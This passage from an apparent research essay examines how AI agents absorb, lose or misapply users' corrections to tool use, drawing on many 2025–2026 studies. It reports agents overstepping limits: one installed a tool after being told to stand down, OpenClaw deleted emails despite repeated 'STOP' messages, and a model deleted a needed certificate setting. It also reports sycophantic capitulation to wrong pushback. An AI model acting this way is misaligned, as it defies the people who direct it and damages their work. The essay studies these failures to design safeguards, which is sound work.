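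Errors of this kind made up 33% of Haiku's analysable mistakes and 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Of Haiku's, 99.5% were on the cautious side. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of its decisions to 6.8%. An agent with the same leaning might avoid web search even where the manager's reason allows it, although playing poker is very different from choosing tools.

### Interrupting the reasoning

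A steering message can arrive while the agent is partway through a long stretch of reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, using mathematics and programming problems without tools. They let a model finish its reasoning, then cut that same reasoning off at a point between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted a message and let the model continue.

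In the tests of corrections, GPT-5 altered each problem, and a message inserted into the tested model's own reasoning restored the original. For example, an altered problem had a jury award scores from 0 to y, and the message corrected the range to 1 to y. The researchers checked every problem by hand. They put the message between markers and used the developer's instructions to tell the model to expect it. Models that saw only the altered problem almost never gave the original problem's answer, so models couldn't pass the test just by remembering a well-known problem.

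Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and late messages did the most damage. Wu and colleagues name three kinds of failure:

- In self-doubt, the model questions the update and goes on with its old reasoning. This accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after corrections.
- In panic, which followed requests to hurry, the model stops reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer. Accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%.
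- In reasoning leakage, which followed orders to stop thinking and answer, the model carries on reasoning inside its answer, which can become ten times as long.

Self-doubt is the failure that matters most for the manager. In one run, Qwen3-8B's reasoning mentioned the update and raised the possibility that the user had made a mistake, but the model kept its earlier result because its calculation seemed consistent. A search of that reasoning for the user's correction would have found it, even though the result hadn't changed. Panic is a reason to leave the word "quickly" out of a correction.

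Wu and colleagues reduced self-doubt by adding a few sentences after the update in the model's own voice, such as "I have verified that the update is provided by the user". This solved the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics problems, but only partly on competition mathematics and programming. A paraphrase worked about as well. The manager usually can't write into the agent's reasoning, but the same update worked almost as well as a new user message. A steering message could therefore say that the correction is deliberate and replaces the earlier approach, though nobody has tested that wording.

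The study's 2026 revision added several models, and newer or larger ones were not clearly more robust to interruptions. GPT-OSS-120B showed all three failures. It leaked less reasoning than GPT-OSS-20B but panicked more often, in 52.8% of cases compared with 30.7%. Nemotron-3-Nano followed the same pattern as the older models.

Outsiders can't interrupt GPT-5.4-Mini's normal reasoning, so Wu and colleagues switched it off and had the model write its thoughts into its answer. The failures appeared there too, but this setup is much weaker than the model's normal reasoning. No comparable test exists for the newest Claude, GPT or Gemini models, because their providers don't let outsiders interrupt the reasoning.

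OpenAI's servers let a GPT-6 model finish the piece of output it is writing before they add a steering message. This may make little difference compared with interrupting mid-thought, because the results hardly changed when Wu and colleagues waited for the end of a paragraph before interrupting Qwen3-8B.

Stronger models also struggled in the web-task tests by Zou and colleagues and in DynaRev, but those tasks are hard even without a mid-task change. *SteerSearch* (2026) studies the problem in models that search as they reason. It describes the goal as answering the user's newest question while reusing evidence the model has already found.

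### Editing the reasoning text

If the agent's reasoning shows where it went wrong, the user might correct the text directly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system for this in *Deep Interaction*. The user edits the model's written reasoning as they would a shared document, and a program compares the original and edited versions. The program shortens the text before the edit and hides the numbers in it, puts the user's changes in bold, and deletes everything after them except section headings.

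A second model then rewrites the result into a short guide. The first model receives this guide and the original question in a new prompt and answers again from the start, instead of continuing from the point of the edit. Zhou and colleagues did this because models given a lightly edited version tended to repeat their old mistakes.

They tested the method on exam questions, many with images, and compared it with ordinary follow-up messages. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly on its first attempt and after one correction of each kind.

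| Questions | First attempt | After one message | After one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 89.1% | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| Gaokao-MM (Chinese university entrance exams) | 68.0% | 80.8% | 87.0% |
| STEM20K (hard problems in four subjects) | 54.2% | 65.2% | 74.9% |

On the hardest set, the model corrected about 24% of its initial wrong answers after a message and about 45% after an edit. Edits also used roughly 40% fewer tokens. With GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, edits also raised the share of corrected steps that were right by 11 to 13 percentage points.

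Most of the corrections came from a program with access to the reference solutions. With the method, students solved 172 of 200 difficult problems after four rounds and the program solved 150, so the program is a reasonable stand-in for a competent person. The method's advantage over Interactive Reasoning, a competing method, was at most about one percentage point.

The comparison with follow-up messages also changes two things at once. The edited version started afresh, while the messages were added to a conversation that still contained the wrong answer, so some of the gain may come from removing the mistake. Gumaan found that the record of a failed call can make a small model more likely to repeat that call.

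Zhou and colleagues list other limits. The user has to notice the faulty step and know how to fix it. If the edit is wrong, the model may follow it and make up a justification. The method also needs reasoning that the user can see and change, which rules out Claude, since developers receive at most a summary of its reasoning.

Models seem to have little defence against bad edits to their reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) reports that models were often no better than chance at spotting changes to their own reasoning, and otherwise only slightly better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), models expressed more doubt right after a change, but this returned to normal within about five sentences.

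Editing the agent's reasoning also removes one sign of change the manager might look for. Suppose an open model runs the company's agent, and the manager replaces "I'll search the web for the figures" with "Our figures have to match internal records, so I'll query the finance database for both quarters." The reason for using the database now appears in the agent's reasoning because the manager wrote it there. Zhou and colleagues measured whether the model got the corrected question right, not whether it did better on a different question afterwards.

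### A test with two new cases

The direct way to check whether the agent's reasoning changed is to give it two new tasks and see which tools it chooses. One should be a task where the manager's reason applies but nothing in the request resembles the revenue report, and the other a task where the request looks similar but the reason doesn't apply.

For the first, the manager can ask for headcount by region, which should come from the personnel system. For the second, the manager can ask for a competitor's revenue last quarter, which sounds almost like the original request but needs a web search.

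| What the agent took from the correction | Headcount by region | Competitor's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the revenue report | Web search: wrong | Web search: right |
| "Always use the finance database" | Finance database: wrong | Finance database: wrong |
| "Never use web search" | Personnel system: right | No web search: wrong |
| "Our own figures come from our own records" | Personnel system: right | Web search: right |

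Both questions are necessary because an agent that merely avoids web search does well on the headcount question, and one that learned nothing does well on the competitor question. Only the agent in the last row gets both right.

The manager should also try both questions on a copy of the conversation from before the correction. If the agent already chooses the personnel system there, its later success on headcount isn't evidence that the correction worked. The hint experiments include a run without a hint for the same reason. Asking each question in its own copy of the corrected conversation is also better, because the agent might otherwise answer the second question by imitating what it did for the first. Codex's fork, for example, makes such copies. The agent's choices also vary by chance, so one try at each question is weak evidence.

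The requests shouldn't mention a source, because a request like "Get our headcount from internal data" tests whether the agent can follow an instruction. Asking "How many people do we have in each region?" instead tests whether it remembers why the instruction mattered.

A further task can show which reason the agent adopted. The manager can offer it that morning's press release as a source for the company's revenue. An agent that only avoids outdated numbers will accept the release, while one that tries to match internal records will first check the release against the database.

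Another variation keeps the request the same and changes the tool. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) describes adding a tool that looks suitable but has one flaw, such as a description saying it returns stale data. An agent that picks the tool has overlooked the flaw. The manager's company could add a tool called "revenue lookup" whose description says it collects figures from press reports. An agent that learned only to avoid the tool named "web search" might well use it to look up the company's own revenue.

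*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a related test of written reasoning. The tester writes a new question that changes the factors the model called decisive, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. The headcount and competitor questions test the manager's reason in the same way, by keeping or removing the fact that the figures belong to the company.

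*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) reports a test much like the headcount question. A system that answers doctors' questions about clinical trials received simulated expert corrections. The researchers drew the corrections from half of the trials and tested the system on the other half, to see whether it had learned rules or just memorised answers. On the unseen trials, 90.5% of its values were correct, up from 84.1% before the corrections. But the system had turned the corrections into small programs and stored queries outside the language model, so the result shows that corrections can carry over to new cases, not that a model took up the reasons behind them.

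None of these experiments had a user correct an agent's tool choice and then tested the agent on both kinds of new case, so it is unknown how often current agents would pass.

### What the test can show about the inside of the model

If the agent passes, and failed the headcount question before the correction, the manager has good evidence that the correction changed its choices in a way that fits the reason. The manager still can't tell whether the model used the sentence about internal records or followed a looser pattern, such as "questions about us go to internal tools", because both would lead to the same choices on these two questions.

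The two rules can lead to different behavior in other cases. Suppose the company has just bought a smaller firm whose staff are not yet in the personnel system, and the manager asks for the combined headcount. An agent following the looser rule might query the personnel system and report a total that is too low. An agent trying to match the records should point out that some of them are missing. Each well-chosen case rules out a likely wrong rule, though some other rule will always fit all the cases the manager has tried.

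The test also doesn't show a lasting change in the model, because the agent's new behaviour depends on the correction staying in its transcript. Even if the agent remembers the correction, it may not follow it in later choices, and passing the test now doesn't establish that it will.

A failure is also ambiguous, because the agent may have missed the reason for the correction, or understood it and misapplied it, as Haiku did with its own poker rule. The agent's written reasoning can help distinguish the two. If the agent states the right rule but draws the wrong conclusion, telling it to apply the rule without exceptions may be enough. If the agent doesn't mention the reason, the manager should probably state it again, even though the agent may have used it without writing it down.

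Testing whether the reasoning text itself determines the choice requires replacing one piece of reasoning with another and observing the action, as Mouseli and Moayedi did. This is possible with an open model, but not with one whose provider hides the reasoning. Asking the agent what it knows is no substitute, because a model can have the right information and still act against it. When Mouseli and Moayedi placed an accurate table of all the locks right before the command, Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 32% of its attempts, compared with 6% after its own reasoning.

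Asking the agent what it would do is more useful. The manager can write "Which tool would you use for our headcount by region, and which for a competitor's revenue? Name one for each." In the poker games, the agents' actions contradicted a clearly marked decision in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. When Wang used a program to pick the decision out of free text, the apparent mismatch was 22% to 26%, mostly because the text mentioned several options in passing. Asking for one named tool avoids that confusion. But in the games, the agents stated their decision and acted on it in the same reply. An agent that names the right tool now may still choose differently when it gets the real question an hour later.

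## When the user's correction is wrong

An agent that follows every correction does well only if the corrections are right. Suppose the manager types "use the finance database, not web search", and the agent redoes the whole comparison from the database. The manager doesn't know that the accounts team hasn't yet entered the final month of last quarter. If the three months were about equal, the database shows 2.8 million for the northern region instead of 4.2 million, and the summary reports a fall of 36% when the real fall was just under 5%. The press article would probably have given a more accurate figure.

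### What the user decides and what the user can get wrong

In one sentence, the manager orders the agent to take the figures from the finance database and assumes that the database holds the whole quarter. The manager may give that order even if the agent disagrees, just as they may forbid searches through an outside service or keep the agent out of the personnel system. But the manager's authority doesn't make the assumption true, so a good agent obeys the order and reports that a month is missing.

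| The manager's correction | What the agent knows | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't use web search for this." | A search would be quicker | Comply |
| "Take both quarters from the finance database." | The database has no rows for the last month | Use the database, and tell the manager that a month is missing |
| "The north grew. Fix the table and send it." | The database shows that northern revenue fell | Show the manager the two figures and ask before sending |

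In the second case, the agent should offer to take the missing month from the press article and leave the choice to the manager, because doing so without permission would break the order and mix two sources again. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that went ahead with installing a tool after its user had told it to stand down. It later explained that the benefits were so large that they must have cancelled the order. This is a single case, but it shows the risk of letting an agent decide when a limit no longer applies.

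In the third case, the agent can't tell who is right. The manager may know about a large invoice that hasn't reached the database, or may be remembering the press article. The agent can find out by asking one question before it sends the email, which, unlike a change to a table, can't be undone. If the manager confirms the growth, the agent can send the new figure and name the manager as its source.

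### How many calls a correction fixes and how many it spoils

In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) measured both effects of commenting on tool calls, using a reviewing model in place of the user. GPT-4o, now an old model, proposed a tool call, and the reviewer read it before it ran. If the reviewer found a mistake, the harness added the reviewer's comment to the transcript as a system message, and GPT-4o tried again. This continued until the reviewer approved the call or the rounds ran out.

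The study used two benchmarks. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard consists of single requests, some of which no available tool can answer. In τ²-Bench, the agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company over many turns and has to follow the company's rules. On the leaderboard, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the reviewer, the reviewer's comments fixed 36.8% of GPT-4o's wrong responses and made 11.7% of its right ones wrong. When GPT-4o was also the reviewer, its comments fixed 30.2% of the wrong responses and made 14.2% of the right ones wrong with simple instructions, compared with 34.9% and 12.9% with better instructions.

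Fixing three times the share that it spoils sounds like a clear gain for the o3-mini reviewer, but a good agent makes many more right calls than wrong ones. If p is the share of first calls that are right, f the share of wrong calls that comments fix, and s the share of right calls that they spoil, then

change in the share of right calls = f × (1 − p) − s × p

The change is zero when p = f / (f + s). For o3-mini, this is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.117), or about 76%. Above that level, the comments do more harm than good.

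| Right calls before comments, of 100 | Wrong calls fixed | Right calls spoiled | Right calls after comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22.1 | 4.7 | 57.4 |
| 60 | 14.7 | 7.0 | 67.7 |
| 76 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 75.9 |
| 90 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 83.2 |

The published results don't fit these rates. When one of the leaderboard's tools suited the request, GPT-4o alone was right 90.9% of the time. The formula predicts a drop to about 84% with the reviewer, but Ta and colleagues report a rise to 91.8%. Elsewhere they define both rates as shares of all test cases. That fits even worse, because GPT-4o would then have been wrong in at least 36.8% of them. Perhaps the rates cover only the calls the reviewer objected to.

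The formula still works on that reading if p is the share of right calls among those that draw a comment, which is also the share that matters for the manager. An agent may choose the right tool 95% of the time, but if the manager objects only to calls that look odd, a much smaller share of those calls will have been right. A manager who comments on everything is closer to the bottom row of the table. The rates themselves would differ for a person, partly because a system message ranks above a user's.

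The reviewer did much of its harm by marking good calls as incomplete because they came without results. This caused needless extra rounds in 23% of cases, and an instruction explaining that the calls had not run yet cut that to 8%.

With the best version of the reviewer, the average success rate on τ²-Bench rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. All of the gain came from the telephone company's tasks, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%, while success fell slightly in the other two areas. The reviewer mainly caught calls that broke the company's rules. Wrong tool choices made up 19% of failures without the reviewer and 22% with it. If that breakdown is for the best version, wrong tools caused failure in about 10% of all tasks both times, so the comments did not reduce the kind of mistake that the manager wants to correct.

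### How agents respond to mistaken blame

Agents can also damage finished work when a user wrongly objects to it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks. The agent either inherited correct work with a record of the reasons for it or did the work itself. It then read in a message or a file that this work had caused a later problem. The agent couldn't access the systems containing the facts that would have cleared the work, so it should have kept the work and asked for evidence. The researchers measured damage by replaying fixed events on the result. In one task, they opened 60 secure connections to a website and counted how many failed.

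Of the fourteen models run in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work least often, in 12.5% of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 most often, in 60.1%. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the website task, an infrastructure lead blamed a certificate setting for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the site needed the setting and that there was no replacement certificate, but deleted the setting anyway, which took the site off secure connections. Three other models kept the setting and asked the provider to check.

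Sonnet 5 made full use of the evidence in 93% of its runs but still damaged the work in 8% of those. The agents did the most damage when the blame came with a lead's authority, as a manager's message does. They also used the evidence less well for work they had just finished and checked than for work they had inherited.

These messages didn't suggest a fix, so the agent chose the harmful change itself. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues tested what happens when the user does suggest one. They gave five models 538 short programs, each with a bug. The models received either a correct diagnosis or a confident one that placed the bug in the wrong part of the code and specified a change there. The table shows how many programs passed every test afterwards.

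| Model | Passed with the correct diagnosis | Passed with the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 518 | 459 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 485 | 323 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 484 | 353 |
| GLM-5 | 466 | 302 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 397 | 313 |

The three open models (the last three rows) did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none. But when the researchers separately asked each model whether the diagnosis pointed to the real cause, the models mostly recognised that it didn't. The test scored only the code the models returned, so mentioning doubts couldn't raise a model's score. The models also ran with little or no reasoning, and they might have objected more in conversation. This gives the manager a reason to ask "Does the finance database have everything we need for this?" before ordering the agent to use it, since a question may bring out doubts that an order doesn't.

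Some wrong corrections come with a false report, such as "I've checked, the database is complete." Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, found that agents often accept such reports without checking them. They used an automated search to find simulated user behaviors that made an agent fail while the task remained solvable. They then compared 139 pairs of GPT-5.4 runs in which the agent succeeded with an ordinary simulated user and failed at the same task with a difficult one.

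When the difficult user gave little information or left a wrong assumption uncorrected, the agent often failed by trusting the user's report without verifying it. Xie and colleagues stress that these are associations, because each user behaviour went with several kinds of failure. Still, if the agent can check a claim with one query, as it can with the missing month, it should do so before relying on the claim.

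### Giving way and thinking again

Tests without tools show more closely what happens when a user disputes an answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed to each of eleven models its own answers, first with one line of pushback added and then without it. Comparing the two separates the effect of the pushback from the ordinary variation between attempts.

On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both changed many answers. Sonnet 4.6 mostly worked the problem out again. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections, and at least 85% of those reworked replies ended up correct. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any working, and when a user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Counting changed answers would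 miss this difference. So after a correction that might be mistaken, the manager can learn little from a changed tool choice unless the agent also shows what it rechecked.

The form of the objection also mattered. GPT-5 mini changed its moral judgments 38 percentage points more often when a user stated the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed doubt. For Haiku 4.5, doubt had the larger effect. Both kinds of objection changed judgments far more often on questions where a model's answers were already split. A choice between two tools that both look reasonable is probably a question of this kind.

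Disputing a very small model's answer usually makes things worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), pushback made the two models give up 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers but correct only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. By the formula above, pushback at those rates helps only if the model's first answer is right less than about a quarter of the time. The imbalance shrinks as models get larger. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that the two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so pushback helps those models if their first answer is right less than about half the time.

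How often a model abandons a correct answer depends more on the model than on the argument against it. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models received counterarguments to answers they had got right. The steadiest model gave up 17.5% of those answers and the least steady 97.3%, while longer arguments changed any one model's rate by at most about 10 points. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that six models gave way more when the conversation included extra turns and invitations to reconsider. Agents that accept feedback mid-task get many such chances to reconsider, although the study did not involve tools.

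### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Under both companies' published guidelines for model behavior, a model can follow a user's decision without agreeing with it. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks the model not to change its position merely to agree with the user. If a request seems to work against the user's broader goals, the model should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision.

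Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Claude should point out when a course of action seems mistaken, while leaving the final decision to the person it works for. When Claude works alone on a long task, waiting for an answer can take a lot of time, so Anthropic wants it to look for ways to ask a person a question and keep working, or to make choices that can be reversed later. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

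For the revenue report, both documents support using the database and mentioning the missing month. Anthropic's also supports asking a question before sending the email. The models don't reliably act this way. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't ask before deleting the certificate setting, and it didn't leave the site in a safe state while it waited for an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in one run in eight.

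### Defer and report, or question before acting

An agent that suspects the user's correction is wrong can follow it and report the problem, or ask a question and wait for the answer. One reason to follow it is that the user may know something that isn't in the agent's transcript. The manager, for example, may have heard from the accounts team that morning. Following the correction also keeps the work moving, and a mistake in a draft does little harm if the agent reports the problem alongside it.

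Training models to resist users can make them worse at accepting corrections that are right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user pushed back without evidence. On fact-checking questions, the training reduced unjustified changes in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 32.9 percentage points. But the model also corrected its wrong answers about 50 points less often when it received real evidence. Even before this training, all four models accepted the same piece of evidence less often when it came as the user's own opinion than as a reference note.

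The reason for an agent to question a correction before following it is that some actions can't be undone. Reporting a problem after the damage is done doesn't help much, and a manager may not read the report. People who check an agent's work also get tired. In the study by He and colleagues, participants began accepting anything plausible.

Which approach is better depends on the costs, and a rough rule follows from them. Let q be the chance that the correction is mistaken, r the chance that a question makes the user notice, L the cost of acting on the mistake, and c the cost of asking, including the wait. Asking is worth it when

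q × r × L > c

Suppose that one correction in 20 is mistaken, that asking a question always reveals the mistake, and that asking takes five minutes. If a mistake would waste 20 minutes of work on a draft, asking saves an average of one minute, less than the five it takes, so the agent should carry on. If a mistake would waste four hours because colleagues act on a wrong email, asking saves an average of 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. When the agent has seen that the database contradicts the manager, the chance of a mistake is far above one in 20, so it should ask even if a mistake would waste only a moderate amount of time.

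The value of r depends on how the agent asks. If it asks only "Are you sure?", the manager can easily say yes without thinking. The manager is more likely to notice the problem if the agent says, "The database has no rows for the last month, so every region will show a large fall. Shall I send it anyway?"

Questioning first only works if agents can tell when not to act, and they do this poorly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks with tools. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other, one changed detail means it should refuse or ask. The agents were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

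Of all the reasons to stop, the models handled conflicting evidence worst, and it is the one that matters most in the manager's third correction. On average, they got both versions right in only 28% of the pairs with conflicting evidence. They were no more careful when a task changed something than when it only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. When the reason to stop came up partway through a task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen it in a tool's result.

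Since the models are unreliable here, the harness can force the pause. Mao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses. Without protection, the models damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. A written rule that required new, checkable evidence before the agent undid any verified work cut this to 13.2%. Blocking destructive calls until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time cut it to 11.9%. Blocking them only when the transcript already showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence cut it to 10.8%.

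All the accusations in that test were false, so it doesn't show how often these measures would hinder a valid correction. The evidence rule looks riskier for the manager, because an agent that applied it broadly might ask for proof before dropping the press article, although the manager is entitled to rule out a source without giving any. Blocking only irreversible steps avoids this. The manager can still change the agent's tools and sources at will, and the harness asks for confirmation only before the agent sends the email.

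## Making a correction last through the task and into later ones

Even when the manager's correction is right and the agent follows it, "Use the finance database, not web search" is only one line in the transcript. The agent can lose it later in the same task, when the harness replaces older text with a summary or when the agent hands work to a sub-agent, a separate agent with its own transcript. A new task starts with an empty transcript, so the correction carries over only if it was stored outside the old one.

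### Losing a correction during the task

A model can follow a correction less closely even while it is still in the transcript. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which models followed a user's stated preference less well after only a few turns of other conversation. The summary made when the context is compacted is a bigger danger, and the model doing the task usually writes it.

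In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source assistant OpenClaw which emails in her inbox it would archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered a summary of the agent's context, and the agent started deleting emails. She said the agent lost her original instruction during the summary, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The developer Simon Willison describes a screenshot in which she writes "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute apart while the agent keeps running commands. The lost instruction can't explain why the agent ignored these later messages.

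Wang and colleagues recreated the situation in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open model. The agent never deleted an email without permission before the summary, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. Those 30 included 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had lost the user's condition and 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it. When the user repeated the condition in the next message, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

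They then planted 15 such instructions, one at a time, in transcripts of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries kept 17% of them on average and most often lost instructions about how to reach an answer, such as the manager's correction. Careful wording helped a little. With one summarising prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9% of plainly worded instructions and 24% of those that began with "This is an important constraint" and explicitly applied to the rest of the session. Instructions also survived more often when they came near the end of the transcript or when the user had repeated them.

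The 17% probably overstates the loss in everyday work, because the planted instructions had little to do with the text around them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 sessions from SWE-chat, the dataset of developers' real work with coding agents. The summaries that followed kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. They lost only 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can reread its files to find out what it is building, but the user's wishes about method usually exist only in the transcript. A summary of the revenue task would therefore probably mention the comparison by region but could easily leave out the source.

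The loss grows with each summary, because the next one builds on it. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary left out about one rule on average and the tenth about two, although the summarising prompt asked for constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. Scores on the same tasks barely changed with the number of summaries, so a manager who looks only at the finished report may not notice that a rule was lost.

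*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) also found that repeated rewriting caused most of the loss when a series of agents took over from one another with short notes. A new agent with the complete record did about as well as the agent that had seen the events firsthand. On the tasks with the largest losses, writing notes from earlier notes instead of the full record caused 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. This suggests copying a correction word for word.

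Some harnesses keep the user's first request in full and summarise only what follows. *RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to work with summaries, does this and also keeps the latest step. This is awkward for the manager, because the request that led to the web search is kept, while the correction lasts only if the summary includes it.

Wang and colleagues propose keeping users' instructions separate from the summary. A small model reads only the user's messages, lists any lasting instructions and attaches the list to each summary. The list kept more than 90% of the planted instructions. On questions with two options, the model chose the action that fitted the instruction in 93% to 96% of cases, up from about 54%. The extra work took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. As described, the small model only adds to the list, so a correction that the user later withdraws might stay on it.

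### Losing a correction on the way to a sub-agent

Agents often give a sub-agent a side task, such as searching many files, to keep the results out of their own transcript. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, each sub-agent starts without the conversation history. It therefore receives the manager's correction only if the main agent includes it in the assignment or the harness supplies it.

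*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured one such loss. In its tasks, a main agent passed coding work to a sub-agent in free text. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the main agent had the exact name of a required data field but never passed it on. The sub-agent may have missed other details too, but field names are easy to trace because they can be searched for in the code. On compliance tasks, where most of these losses occurred, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others.

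A main agent can also weaken a correction when passing it on. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented office tasks in which an action needed an approval that nobody had given. One model call correctly identified the missing approval, another wrote a hand-over note, and a third chose an action after reading the note but not the full policy. When the note stated the requirement directly, the third call never took the forbidden action. After the requirement had passed through several summaries, it was no longer stated as binding in 97% of cases, and the third call took the forbidden action in 32%. Sometimes the note still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality.

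The prompts steered the writers towards particular kinds of note, so these rates measure the effect of weak notes but not how common they are. In one comparison, the agent took the forbidden action 81% of the time after reading a weak note. Adding only the missing prerequisite to the note lowered the rate to 73%, while adding only a label with an instruction to stop cut it to zero. The main agent should therefore write "Do not search the web for our revenue" in the assignment, not just "The figures have to match our records."

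Giving the sub-agent the whole conversation avoids this loss, but *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) found that some smaller models did worse this way because they acted on conclusions that the main agent had already replaced. In the revenue task, the sub-agent would receive the press article's figures along with the manager's correction.

### Why having the rule in view isn't enough

Many products carry corrections into later tasks with a memory, which saves notes about the user and adds the relevant ones to each new transcript. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having these notes is enough for an agent to follow them.

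The researchers took 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months and found 142 cases in which the user corrected something the agent had done. They picked 19 of these by hand to use as tasks, with 29 checks of the user's preferences, such as whether the agent had removed its temporary files. They removed the preferences from the task descriptions and drew the rules and memories from the other 123 cases. Six models then did the tasks with different kinds of help.

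| What the agent had besides the task | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five notes from Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the written rules that applied to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 written rules | 55.0% |
| The applicable rules, each with a scope and a check during the work | 70.1% |

Even with every rule in the transcript, the agents broke almost half of the preferences. Showing them only the relevant rules didn't help, so too much text wasn't the main cause. Some agents acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan, but their finished work didn't follow it. Others recognised the preference but put the immediate task first.

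A written rule depends on the agent remembering it at the right moment. "Remove temporary files before stopping" matters at the end of the task, perhaps hundreds of steps after the agent read it. The scoped version specifies when the rule applies and what to inspect (in this case, the final state of the folder), and a checker looks at the result.

The diagnostic has only 174 results (six models on 29 checks), so the rise from 55.0% to 70.1% is about 26 results. All the preferences came from one person. The last condition added a scope and a check together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

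### How TellOnce turns a correction into a rule

TellOnce doesn't change the model. A separate process reads the user's messages and maintains a library of rules, which it applies in later tasks. It works in five steps:

1. A model decides whether the message may contain a lasting correction. In doubtful cases, it assumes that it does.
2. With the recent conversation for context, the system works out what the user rejected, what remains acceptable and what the agent should do in future. It has to support this with the user's exact words.
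3. It compares the result with the existing rules, then reuses, revises or replaces one of them, or adds a new rule. It doesn't store instructions for the current task only.
4. It tries to write a check for the rule. A program can check simple things, such as a word limit, and a model checks rules that need interpretation. Before the check goes live, another model call has to agree with it on several invented examples. A clear rule without a reliable check remains as advice, and an ambiguous rule stays inactive.
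5. In a later task, the system shows the agent the rules that apply and checks its work before a tool call, after it produces a file or before it sends its answer. The system can reject a call or ask the agent to revise its work, up to three times per user message in the main tests. The agent can appeal once per answer.

A correction's scope depends on the user's wording. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" applies only to that task, while "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for the project. The manager's original sentence, "use the finance database, not web search", doesn't include a duration or a kind of work, so TellOnce would probably treat it as an instruction for the revenue report and store nothing.

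Suppose the manager instead writes "From now on, take our own revenue from the finance database, because it has to match our internal records." The stored rule might then look like this:

| Part of the rule | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Take revenue figures from the finance database |
| Scope | All later tasks |
| Condition | The task needs the company's own revenue |
| Exception | None stated, though a new instruction from the manager takes precedence |
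| When to check | Before a web search runs |
| Evidence | The request and the proposed search |
| Violation | A search for the company's own revenue |
| Not applicable | A search for another company's revenue |

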